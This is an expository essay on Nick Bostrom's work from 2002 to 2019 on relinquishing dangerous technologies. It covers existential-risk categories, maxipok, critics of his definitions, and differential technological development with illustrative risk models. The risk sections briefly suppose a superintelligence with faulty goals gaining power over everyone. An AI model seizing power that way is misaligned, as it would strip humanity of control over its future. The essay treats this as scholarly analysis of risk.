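# From existential risk typology to the urn of inventions: Nick Bostrom on whether dangerous technologies can be forgone, 2002–2019

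## Joy's call for relinquishment and where Bostrom started

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who has spent much of his career studying how technology could destroy or permanently cripple human civilization. Six papers and a book that he wrote between 2002 and 2019 bear on whether humanity can choose not to have a dangerous technology once it is possible.

Relinquishment means deliberately leaving a technology, or a whole field of research, undeveloped because of its dangers. It can be general, which would stop all invention roughly where it is, or limited to chosen lines of work. Limited relinquishment sounds far more reasonable, but someone has to decide which work to give up and deal with the people who pursue it anyway. Most of the argument since 2000 has been about those two tasks.

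### Joy's essay

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, set off the debate with his call for relinquishment. He had written software that grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and had co-chaired the US president's advisory committee on information technology, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. Karin (2000), who directed the American supercomputing partnership NPACI, noted that July that Joy's article was attracting a lot of attention and that Joy had repeated his worries at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN.

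In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Joy had until then thought of this as science fiction. The following summer the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from individual molecules had become practical. Joy now expected computing power to keep growing at its old pace for another thirty years. He expected machines in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough for the intelligent robots Kurzweil had in mind.

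Joy feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated as GNR. His worry about genetics was fairly narrow: someone might create a plague that kills widely but selectively, whether as a weapon, by accident or in an act of terrorism. In nanotechnology he feared "gray goo", tiny self-copying machines that outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust. In robotics he feared intelligent machines that could make evolved copies of themselves. He drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared humanity's prospects against superior robots to those of South America's marsupials after the northern mammals arrived.

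Joy distinguished these fields from nuclear weapons first by self-replication, since one robot can become many but a bomb goes off only once. He was equally concerned about access. Building a nuclear weapon required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale operations. He expected knowledge alone to suffice for GNR, which would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. He added that governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing GNR for profit and for customers who wanted the results, which makes the whole problem harder.

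Before proposing relinquishment, Joy rejected two alternatives, moving into space and building defensive shields. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger would probably follow those who left. As for shields, Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, had suggested a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy answered that such a system might attack the biosphere itself, as in autoimmune disease, and that shields against any of the three technologies would either come too late or be as dangerous as the thing they guarded against. He asserted this more than he argued it, but the claim matters because his critics, including Bostrom, put much of their hope in developing defences before the dangers arrive.

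That left "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This is limited relinquishment. Joy thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if developed with care, and he wrote of giving up "certain" GNR technologies. But it is hard to tell how limited the relinquishment would be, because he never listed the experiments or products that would have to stop.

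Joy had more to say about enforcement, and his model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. As he told it, the United States realized that creating these weapons would take enormous effort but that rogue nations or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country was safer without them. A treaty on biological weapons followed in 1972 and one on chemical weapons in 1993. Joy wanted a similar inspection regime for GNR, but on an unprecedented scale and covering cyberspace as well as physical sites. Companies would get new protection for their intellectual property in exchange for openness. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle on colleagues where necessary. He admitted that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy.

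Joy's precedent, the US decision to abandon biological weapons, is weaker than he made it look. By his own account, the weapons made the United States less safe, and they had few other uses. Giving up genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would mean giving up possible cures, better crops and very cheap goods. Joy also described the Baruch Plan, which fits his proposal less well. The plan, presented to the United Nations in 1946, grew out of a proposal that states hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. It was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

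### More's reply

The philosopher Max More answered Joy within weeks. He had co-founded the Extropy Institute, a group devoted to radically improving the human condition. The institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) gives his two main objections, that relinquishment cannot work and that it would be wrong even to try.

Max More's first objection concerned a condition in Joy's essay, "If we could agree, as a species". He replied that six billion people do not and will not agree to forgo technologies that promise massive benefits, which many of them desperately need, along with the means of attack and defence. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he saw no way to stop every company, state and hidden group from working on technologies that are harder to detect.

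Max More then asked what would happen if only some people complied. He put the chances of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, so partial relinquishment was the outcome to plan for. He thought it worse than none, because the responsible would disarm themselves and leave the powerful tools to the hateful and the authoritarian. He therefore wanted open societies to speed up development and to work on nanotechnological defences, ways of deactivating engineered pathogens, and limits on runaway artificial intelligence.

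The ethical objection concerns what relinquishment would sacrifice. More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a small sacrifice protects against an enormous loss. The wager works only if the sacrifice is small, and More counted among the losses the billions who would go on dying of diseases that the new technologies might cure. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he would not call it the most ethical choice, because he found mere survival an inadequate goal compared with knowledge and progress. Few readers will agree with that claim, and the practical objection does not depend on it. Bostrom did not agree either. In 2002 he proposed that avoiding existential disaster should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting on behalf of humankind as a whole.

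More's case is strong against a worldwide ban on three entire fields, but weaker against a narrower restriction. He accepted what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment, in which developers voluntarily give up an inherently dangerous design where a safer one exists. For example, Drexler had recommended nanomachines that stop working without some uncommon ingredient. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which the machines depend on instructions sent from a central source and so cannot copy themselves in the wild. Joy and More were both willing to leave some technology unbuilt, but they disagreed about how much, and about whether anyone could enforce such limits on those who were unwilling.

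More's alternative also has a gap. If a few hidden groups can defeat a ban, they can also attack the open societies that raced ahead, whose defences then have to hold every time. Joy thought destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones, and More gave no reason to think the opposite. He argued only that people with the most advanced knowledge stand a better chance than people without it, which may well be true but doesn't show that they would be safe.

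Kurzweil (2000) replied similarly in *Promise and Peril* that October, arguing that the developments were inevitable and recommending ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. According to the summary in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that Joy had reached his predictions through reason, which is a poor guide to the future on its own. Kurzweil agreed with Dertouzos's conclusion but wrote an impassioned letter about how Dertouzos had reached it.

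### Transhumanism, nanotechnology and the 2001 talk

More and Bostrom both belonged to the small transhumanist movement. Bostrom (2003) defined transhumanism in *The Transhumanist FAQ* as the view that it is possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally through applied reason, especially with technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. The definition also includes studying the dangers of such technologies. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. Bostrom (2005) recalled in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that one of its aims was to develop a more academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings.

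Someone who expects technology to abolish ageing will count any delay caused by relinquishment in lives. In the FAQ, Bostrom calculated that because about 150,000 people die each day, a week's delay in life extension would mean roughly a million avoidable deaths. He asked those who argue for bans or moratoria to consider that figure carefully. The calculation assumes that the technology works and that people can get it.

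Around 2000, this circle was most occupied with molecular nanotechnology, an anticipated method of building complex objects to atomic specification. Its central device, the assembler, would be a molecular machine with submicroscopic arms under computer control. It would hold reactive molecules in place so that each chemical reaction added a chosen piece to the object under construction. Ribosomes do something comparable in living cells, building proteins from amino acids according to genetic instructions. An advanced assembler could make almost any chemically stable structure, including a copy of itself. Self-copying assemblers could produce goods cheaply and in abundance, but they could also replicate out of control, a scenario known as gray goo.

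Drexler had set out the idea in *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and that year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for it. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that non-biological assemblers are impossible. Bostrom sided with Drexler, writing in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, though he granted that the difficulty and timing were very hard to predict. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers quite likely within twenty years, and Bostrom's FAQ reported a common guess of around 2018, give or take a decade. Joy's twenty years passed without an assembler, which is worth remembering whenever nanotechnology is used as the leading example of a threat. The problem does not depend on nanotechnology, however, since any cheap, self-copying and destructive technology would raise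 the same question.

Bostrom came to the subject with a background in theoretical physics, computational neuroscience, logic and artificial intelligence as well as philosophy, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. While at the London School of Economics, Bostrom (1997) proposed a new type of philosophy aimed at prediction in *Predictions from Philosophy?*. By 2001 he was teaching at Yale. In April of that year he spoke in Palo Alto at the Foresight Institute's senior associates gathering, an annual meeting for its supporters. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015) records the title of his talk, which continued "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". The organizers had advertised Joy among those coming to the previous year's gathering, according to a notice that Grigg (2000) forwarded to an e-mail list.

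On 12 May 2001 Bostrom announced a "presentable version" of the paper by e-mail and invited people to read it on his website. In a note for Foresight's site, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute and mentioned that he had given destructive nanotechnology particular attention. The abstract he circulated that May named only nanotechnology and machine intelligence. By publication he had added nuclear holocaust to the opening as a well-known threat.

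The finished version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had begun as the World Transhumanist Association's *Journal of Transhumanism*. The paper is about the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. The text gives little support for reading it as an answer to Joy, though the dates and setting might suggest that. Bostrom says in a footnote that the recent controversy around Joy's article drew attention to some of the same issues, includes the article in his reference list, and thanks Joy, among others, for discussions. He argues that bans on commercially valuable technologies would not fully prevent their development, but he never sets out Joy's proposal or attributes the case for bans to him.

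He did both a year later in the FAQ. Bostrom reported that Joy wanted research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology stopped, and then listed the replies: a worldwide ban was unrealistic and would forgo enormous benefits; the poorest people might accept more risk for a better life; and a ban could increase the danger by delaying protective technologies and by weakening those who obeyed it relative to those who did not. He suggested that influencing the order of inventions was more promising than a "blanket ban". That phrase overstates the breadth of Joy's proposal, and a blanket ban is easier to argue against than a selective one. The FAQ is also weaker evidence of Bostrom's personal views than the 2002 paper, since it began in 1998 as a near-consensus statement for the movement, with comments from more than fifty people.

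His main works on the question appeared in this order:

- 2002: *Existential Risks* classifies the disasters that could end or cripple humanity's future.
- 2006: *What is a Singleton?* describes a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.
- 2011: *Information Hazards* sorts the harms that can come from spreading true information.
- 2013: *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* revises the classification of 2002.
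- 2014: *Superintelligence*, a book, examines machines that far exceed human intelligence.
- 2016: *The Unilateralist's Curse*, written with Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, analyses harmful steps that any one of many actors can take alone.
- 2019: *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might destroy the civilization that draws it.

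## Existential risks sorted by how they would end human potential (2002–2013)

### The grid and the definition

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom measured a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly each of them would suffer) and its probability. He set probability aside and crossed three levels of scope with two of intensity, which gives six kinds of risk:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
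|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Endurable risks can still be horrible. Bostrom counted a conventional world war and a decade-long Nazi-style empire as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either. A terminal risk would annihilate its targets or irreversibly cripple them, radically reducing their potential to live the life they aspire to. For a single person, terminal risks include death, permanent severe brain damage and a life sentence in prison.

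An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity could therefore survive an existential disaster.

The probabilities are subjective, which matters in a paper about technologies that nobody had yet built. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first man-made existential risk because people have to act on the best estimate they have at the time.

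The grid has at least one gap. Ageing kills everyone, so it looks both global and terminal, yet the species survives. In 2008 Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković added a further level of scope, "transgenerational". In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) suspected that ageing was the reason, and objected that the new level mixes space with time. The revised grid has no box for a survivable mutation that parents pass to their children, which is personal in any one generation but can continue indefinitely. This fault is fairly easy to repair, but the word "potential" has caused much more trouble.

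### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential risks by how each would affect humanity's chance of reaching posthumanity. He used that term for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives.

A bang is the extinction of intelligent life in a relatively sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate. Bostrom listed eleven in rough order of probability, though he offered the ranking more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first. Someone malicious might release self-copying machines to eat the biosphere, poison it or block out the sunlight. Like Joy, Bostrom thought such machines would be hard to regulate and considerably easier to develop than a defence against them, so he expected a period of vulnerability. Even if the defence came first,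 states with nanotechnology might start an arms race in which each had reason to strike before the others.

Nuclear war came second. Bostrom argued that it qualifies as an existential risk as long as we can't be sure it wouldn't kill everyone. Scientists understood its effects on the climate poorly, and future arms races could produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War. Survivors might also face the collapse of civilization.

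The third risk was that we live in a computer simulation and whoever runs it shuts it down. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth and a genetically engineered virus fifth. Accidental gray goo was only sixth because engineers can build in safeguards like the one Drexler recommended, which a malicious builder could leave out. The remaining places went, in order, to something unforeseen, physics experiments, natural disease, asteroids and comets, and runaway global warming. The order deserves less confidence than the list itself because it puts an unbuilt technology first.

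In a crunch, human life continues but humanity permanently loses its potential to develop into posthumanity. Civilization might collapse after using up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, leaving the survivors unable to rebuild. Or the transition to posthumanity might be too difficult to ever complete, which Bostrom called "technological arrest". He thought crunches much less likely than bangs and advised against letting them dominate anyone's thinking unless technological and economic development slowed substantially.

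In a shriek, humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but only an extremely narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. Bostrom's main example was an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer, that improves itself so fast that it gains power over everyone else and arranges the world to suit its own preferences. A superintelligence with faulty goals could do the same, though this risk counts as a bang or a shriek depending on what the machine does with its power. Bostrom gave shrieks a substantial probability.

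In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises, but the things we value gradually and irrevocably disappear from it or survive only to a minuscule degree. Bostrom worried mainly that evolution could cause this. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so competition among them would run far faster than among animals. Minds that spent resources on play or other unproductive "hobbies" would lose ground to those that did not, and the winners might not even be conscious. He thought the only remedy might be a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The other whimper he considered was slow conquest by hostile aliens, which he thought could be left to future generations.

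### The estimate of 25 per cent

Bostrom then gave his subjective opinion that putting the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent would be misguided, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher.

He did not calculate this figure. In principle, one could assign a probability to every scenario and subtract the total from one to get the chance of success, but Bostrom gave only the rough rankings. He also discussed several indirect arguments, which rest on general features of the world. One concerns the absence of any visible alien civilization. This absence implies at least one extremely improbable step between an Earth-like planet and a civilization detectable from afar. If that step lies ahead of us, most civilizations at our stage probably destroy themselves. Bostrom thought the evidence was consistent with the step being behind us, perhaps at the origin of the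 first self-copying molecules, so we can learn little from this argument.

Bostrom also argued that humanity's long survival is weak evidence that it is safe, because people can only find themselves on a planet where life has survived, however rare such planets are. He drew on his own simulation argument as well. It holds that anyone who denies that we live in a simulation must accept either that we are almost certain never to become posthuman or that almost no posthuman civilization has anyone who runs large numbers of simulations of their ancestors. He took this as a reason for pessimism because it narrows the range of plausible good futures. He admitted that the psychological research on how people misjudge risk was ambiguous.

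None of this produces a number, and Bostrom said he lacked the room to explain how the indirect arguments add up, so the 25 per cent is an informed hunch. He set no deadline for it and counted all four classes of risk, including disasters that people would survive. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, misquoted it as the chance of self-annihilation within the next 100 years. Bostrom's practical advice doesn't depend on the figure, since he thought even a probability of about 1 per cent would merit very serious attention.

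### Technological arrest

In each of the four classes, the top risks come from human activity, and the worst of them come from advanced technology. Bostrom still concluded that humanity would be less safe without it, because a failure to develop technological civilization would itself be an existential disaster, a type of crunch called technological arrest. "Without technology," he wrote, "our chances of avoiding existential risks would therefore be nil."

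This follows from the definitions. A crunch is the permanent loss of humanity's potential to become posthuman. Becoming posthuman takes technology well beyond what exists now. Permanent general relinquishment would prevent anyone from developing that technology, so it would be a crunch, and every crunch is an existential disaster. The argument holds however dangerous the technology is. Even if Bostrom had granted Joy that robotics and nanotechnology would probably kill everyone, permanent general relinquishment would still have counted as a certain disaster.

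"Technological arrest" is a poor name for a deliberate halt. When Bostrom introduced the term, he was thinking only of the difficulty of the transition, and he said in a footnote that human activities could not properly be the cause. A decision to stop inventing is a human activity, so it fits better under another of his crunches, in which a static social order stops progress. But the definition of a crunch does not specify a cause, so the conclusion holds under either heading.

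Relinquishing a technology need not count as a crunch if the ban is temporary or limited. A fifty-year moratorium would delay posthumanity without making it impossible, and a permanent ban on doomsday viruses wouldn't prevent it, since becoming posthuman doesn't require them. It is unclear whether Joy's proposal would have been a crunch, because he left its limits so vague. Giving up all of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for good probably would have been, since transhumanists expected longer lives and better minds from those fields, but giving up only a few dangerous applications would not.

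### World government as a cause of disaster

The static social order that Bostrom described in most detail was a misguided world government. He imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement coming to dominate the world and using advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself against revolt. By enforcing general relinquishment, such a government might keep humanity below the posthuman level for ever, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom noted that progress could also stall without enforcement, since many regions have struggled to build institutions that support growth, and in many places progress has stood still or retreated for long periods.

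World government appears again among the shrieks, as an intolerant regime that permits only a very small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain, perhaps because of mistaken religious or ethical convictions. A small group could set up such a regime if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals.

These governments are existential risks because nobody can remove them. A global tyranny that lasted ten years would count as endurable on Bostrom's grid, however many people it murdered. He did not object to global authority as such, and he mentioned a democratic world government as one possible form of singleton. But the powers he feared in the crunch scenario overlap with those needed to enforce relinquishment. An inspection regime like the one Joy wanted might also be able to suppress its critics if it were strong enough to stop every hidden laboratory.

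### Maxipok

Bostrom ended the paper with a rule of thumb for moral action that he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any outcome without an existential disaster. He gave the rule such priority because the loss from such a disaster would be enormous, but he did not present it as absolute, since there are other moral objectives.

Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best. The worst possible outcome of every action is doom, because no action can reduce existential risk to zero. For example, a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach us at any moment. Someone following maximin would therefore have to choose whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near, which Bostrom said means that everyone should start partying. Someone following maxipok would instead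 try to make doom less likely.

Under maxipok, any course with some chance of an okay outcome is better than a truly permanent halt to invention, which has none. Suppose further invention carried a 99 per cent risk of extinction, while a halt would give everyone safe and comfortable lives for a million years. Invention would still be the better choice under maxipok. Bostrom never endorsed this conclusion, and he could reject it because he offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. But it does follow from the rule, which divides outcomes into okay and not okay without considering how bad the bad ones are.

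### The 2013 revision

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom stopped using posthumanity as the yardstick. He replaced it with technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the maximum feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. The new classes match the old ones roughly as follows:

| 2002 | 2013 | What happens in the 2013 version |
|---|---|---|
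| Bangs | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Crunches | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, keeps collapsing or levels off |
| Shrieks | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in an irredeemably flawed way |
| Whimpers | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity, then loses its prospects before it can fulfil them |

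The change closed a gap in the 2002 scheme, which had no category for a slow extinction in which birth rates dwindled over centuries until nobody remained. This was too gradual for a bang, a crunch required human life to continue, and shrieks and whimpers required posthumanity. Bostrom had mentioned gradual loss of fertility among the bangs he left out as too unlikely, although it did not meet his own definition of a bang. In 2013 it counts as human extinction. The sudden destruction of an advanced civilization moves from the bangs to subsequent ruination, because timing now matters rather than speed. Whimpers match their new category least closely. If a mature civilization decays because of the way it began, one could call this a flawed realisation as easily as subsequent ruination.

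Bostrom also changed the definition of existential risk to refer to *premature* extinction and the destruction of humanity's potential for *desirable* development. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity must die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction is a catastrophe only when it comes early. Bostrom had already made an exception for this inevitable extinction in 2002, but in a separate passage on the exhaustion of cosmic resources.

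In 2002, the word "desirable" appeared in the definition of a shriek but not in that of a crunch, so permanently failing to become posthuman counted as a disaster whether or not posthumanity was worth having. From 2013 on, humanity had to lose something good for the loss to count. But the classes were still defined by technological maturity, so a society that permanently leveled off below it fell under permanent stagnation, and general relinquishment of technology remained an existential disaster. Bostrom even wrote that permanently ruling out a transformative change in human biology might in itself be an existential catastrophe.

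### Is lost potential a disaster?

Verdoux complained in 2009 that the definition was "highly theory-dependent", because it implicitly refers to a posthuman future and assumes that such a future is desirable. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, argued that no fact could settle what humanity's potential is. A transhumanist may equate it with growing productivity, knowledge and power. An anarcho-primitivist, who wants people to return to hunting and gathering, may say that humanity fulfils its potential by giving up technology, so further invention would be the disaster. Torres also noted that the definition does not specifically protect humans. If fanatical digital minds exterminated us, then colonized the cosmos and lived happily, Earth-originating intelligent life would have survived and apparently fulfilled its potential.

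The best-known version of this objection is in Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021). They imagined people living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definitions, that future is an existential disaster, as is near-term extinction in a nuclear war. They blamed this result on a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being), and strong longtermism (the view that, at least in some situations, the best choice is the one with the best effects on the far future). They argued that few people hold all three views, and that it is risky to use such a rare outlook to decide which dangers matter to everyone.

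Cremer and Kemp's evidence about rarity is thin. They cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, but this describes only the association's members, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how the wider public would answer. Putting two outcomes in one category also doesn't make them equally bad, since a category can include both dreadful outcomes and merely very disappointing ones. But the complaint does succeed against maxipok, because a person following that rule would treat the peaceful billion years and the nuclear war alike, as failures to reach an okay outcome.

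A sharper objection follows from Bostrom's own grid, where he called a disaster terminal if it would destroy its victims' potential to live the sort of life *they aspire to*. By that test, a permanent halt would be terminal only if it stopped humankind from living as it wished. When he moved from individuals to the species, Bostrom replaced the victims' aspirations with posthumanity, openly but without arguing for the change. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, their history of the field, describe its first wave as explicitly transhumanist, and Cremer and Kemp grant that Bostrom's transhumanist commitments are at least transparent, so readers can reject them.

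One option is to study extinction alone, as the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) does for its own purposes while citing Bostrom's broader definition. Greaves rejects the extinction-only definition because it leaves out cases almost everyone would want to include, such as a permanent global tyranny or a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

A better reply on Bostrom's behalf comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines humanity's potential as the set of all futures open to it. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on which future to choose. On this view, one can oppose a permanent halt without being a transhumanist, because the halt would let one generation decide for all the others. A technological society could later choose a simpler life, but a truly permanent halt could never be reversed. I find this asymmetry the most persuasive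 argument for treating stagnation as a disaster.

Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can keep every future open. Avoiding dangers involves trade-offs between values, and someone has to decide which futures count as dystopias before the long reflection begins. Going ahead with a dangerous technology can also close off futures, and if it causes extinction, it closes off all of them. The asymmetry is therefore a reason to continue inventing only if the risk of doing so is low enough.

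Greaves concludes that humanity's potential is best understood as expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. An existential catastrophe is then an event that destroys a large fraction of that sum. She rejects equating potential with the best future that remains possible, because on that definition a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown would leave humanity's potential intact.

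She does not apply this to relinquishment, but a made-up example shows what would follow. Suppose immediate, painless extinction is worth 0, a good technological future 100 and a safe but permanent halt 10. If invention has a 75 per cent chance of success, the most that Bostrom's estimate allows, and otherwise ends in extinction, its expected value is 75. Halting would lose almost nine tenths of that and would clearly be a catastrophe. If the chance of success is only 8 per cent, halting is an improvement. If someone values the peaceful billion years after a halt at 70, halting loses only 5 of the 75, even at Bostrom's most favourable odds. Whether stopping is a disaster then depends on how dangerous the technology is and how good life without it would be, neither of which matters under the 2002 definition.

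People can reject the definition and still oppose relinquishment. Verdoux, who criticized it, accepted that advanced technology would raise the risk of self-annihilation but thought relinquishment more dangerous. Verdoux argued that hunting and gathering could not feed today's population, and that a moratorium on genetic engineering or nanotechnology would drive the work underground, to hobbyists less careful than professionals in controlled laboratories. Verdoux did not show that hobbyists could get as far as an open, well-funded field, so a moratorium may be less dangerous than this argument suggests. Still, the argument concerns what would happen if people tried to enforce a ban, which a definition of disaster cannot settle.

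## Changing the order of inventions when bans would leak (2002)

Near the end of the 2002 paper, Bostrom made a practical argument against relying on bans that does not depend on how one defines a disaster. He argued that bans do not reliably stop people from developing attractive technologies, and that it makes more sense to influence the order in which technologies arrive. He called this differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, so that the protection arrives first.

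The idea is much older than the name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg traces it to the followers of Mo Zi, a philosopher of China's Warring States era. They spread knowledge of siege defence to threatened cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

### Why bans leak

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent people from developing a feasible technology that could make a lot of money. At least in the world of 2002, where many powers acted independently and surveillance was fairly limited, he considered it exceedingly difficult to make a ban completely watertight for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories.

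Bostrom thought an imperfectly enforced ban might be enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals. The damage from these chemicals grows with the amount released, so a ban that stops 95 per cent of production prevents roughly 95 per cent of the damage. But one nanobot that copies itself in the wild can make all the rest, so if a ban stops 95 of 100 would-be builders, any one of the other five can still destroy the biosphere.

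This argument is missing a step, because hardly anyone would buy a nanobot that eats the biosphere, so commercial demand can't be what makes a ban on it leak. Buyers would want the assembler, which could make nearly any product cheaply and could also make the nanobot. Once assemblers are common, a ban on the nanobot alone is hard to enforce, and banning assemblers means giving up the products they make.

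Bostrom continued that people can influence how fast various technologies develop and possibly their sequence, though he admitted that how much depends on who "we" are. But slowing dangerous technologies is half of his principle, and a leaky ban is one way to slow them. His argument is therefore a reason not to rely on a ban forever, but it doesn't rule out using one in the meantime. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, found the passage too dismissive for this reason. He compared bans to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also doubted that a technology's commercial potential is fixed. Public opposition never ended nuclear power, but Nielsen found it plausible that such opposition stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop.

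The history of bans mostly supports Bostrom's conditions. Sandberg reviewed a long list of attempts and concluded that none had been watertight. In the 1990s, the United States failed to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad because computer code is too easy to copy and send. Bans have done better where a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure (as nuclear weapons do), where few people want it (as with human reproductive cloning), or where a single authority makes the decision. States have also largely respected a 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which was issued before anyone had used them on a battlefield. Limited relinquishment has a reasonable record, but mostly with technologies that, unlike Joy's three fields, are easy to see or easy to live without.

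### The gap between attack and defence

In nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers could obtain offensive capabilities. The main defence would be a global immune system against hostile replicators, as Drexler had suggested. Bostrom expected the replicators to be easier to build than the immune system, so without intervention they would probably come first. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons and their means of delivery for as long as possible.

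Bostrom knew that medicine might not keep up. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had recently and accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

Bostrom gave no figures for the period of vulnerability before a defence arrives, but a simple model with made-up numbers shows why its length matters. Suppose that the dangerous technology exists, the defence does not, and each month brings a 1 per cent chance that someone causes a terminal disaster. The chance of surviving one month is 0.99 and the chance of surviving *n* months is 0.99ⁿ, so the total risk over *n* months is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The last column shows the same calculation for a monthly chance of 0.5 per cent.

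| Length of the gap | Total risk at 1% a month | Total risk at 0.5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 21% | 11% |
| 60 months | 45% | 26% |
| 120 months | 70% | 45% |
| 300 months | 95% | 78% |

Shortening the gap between the weapon and the defence from 60 months to 24 cuts the risk by more than half. The reduction is the same whether the defence comes three years sooner or the weapon three years later. If the defence never comes, the risk keeps rising towards certainty.

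As the last column also shows, a leaky ban that halves the monthly chance of disaster lowers the total risk over 60 months from 45 per cent to 26 per cent, about as much as halving the gap would. If nobody ever builds a defence, the same ban only doubles the time it takes to reach any given level of risk. A leaky ban is therefore worth having when researchers use the extra time to work on a defence.

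Slowing all research equally would be a mistake in this model, at least once the weapon exists. If defensive research ran at half speed, a gap of 60 months would become one of 120, and the total risk would rise from 45 per cent to 70 per cent. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Defenders can use everything science has discovered, as large organizations can, while attackers have only what small organizations can use, which lags a fixed number of years behind. If science grows by 2 per cent a year and the lag is 20 years, the science available to defenders is 49 per cent ahead of that available to attackers. At 1 per cent growth it is only 22 per cent ahead, so a slowdown helps the attackers catch up.

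That result depends on the lag. In the same model, artificial intelligence can give small organizations a share of the newest capabilities, and the benefit of faster science disappears if that share reaches 100 per cent. Joy was worried about just this kind of access for individuals and small groups. The model also measures safety as the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities, which is a poor measure if a single weapon without a defence could kill everyone.

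The gap calculation assumes that the monthly danger is constant, though it would probably grow as the technology spread, and that the defence works perfectly once it arrives. It also leaves out dangers that come all at once. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk? (2022)* distinguishes state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step risk, which comes with a single transition such as the creation of superintelligence. Waiting adds to state risk but can reduce step risk if people use the time to prepare. On this view, a delay is worthwhile only while another year of safety research removes more risk than another year of waiting adds.

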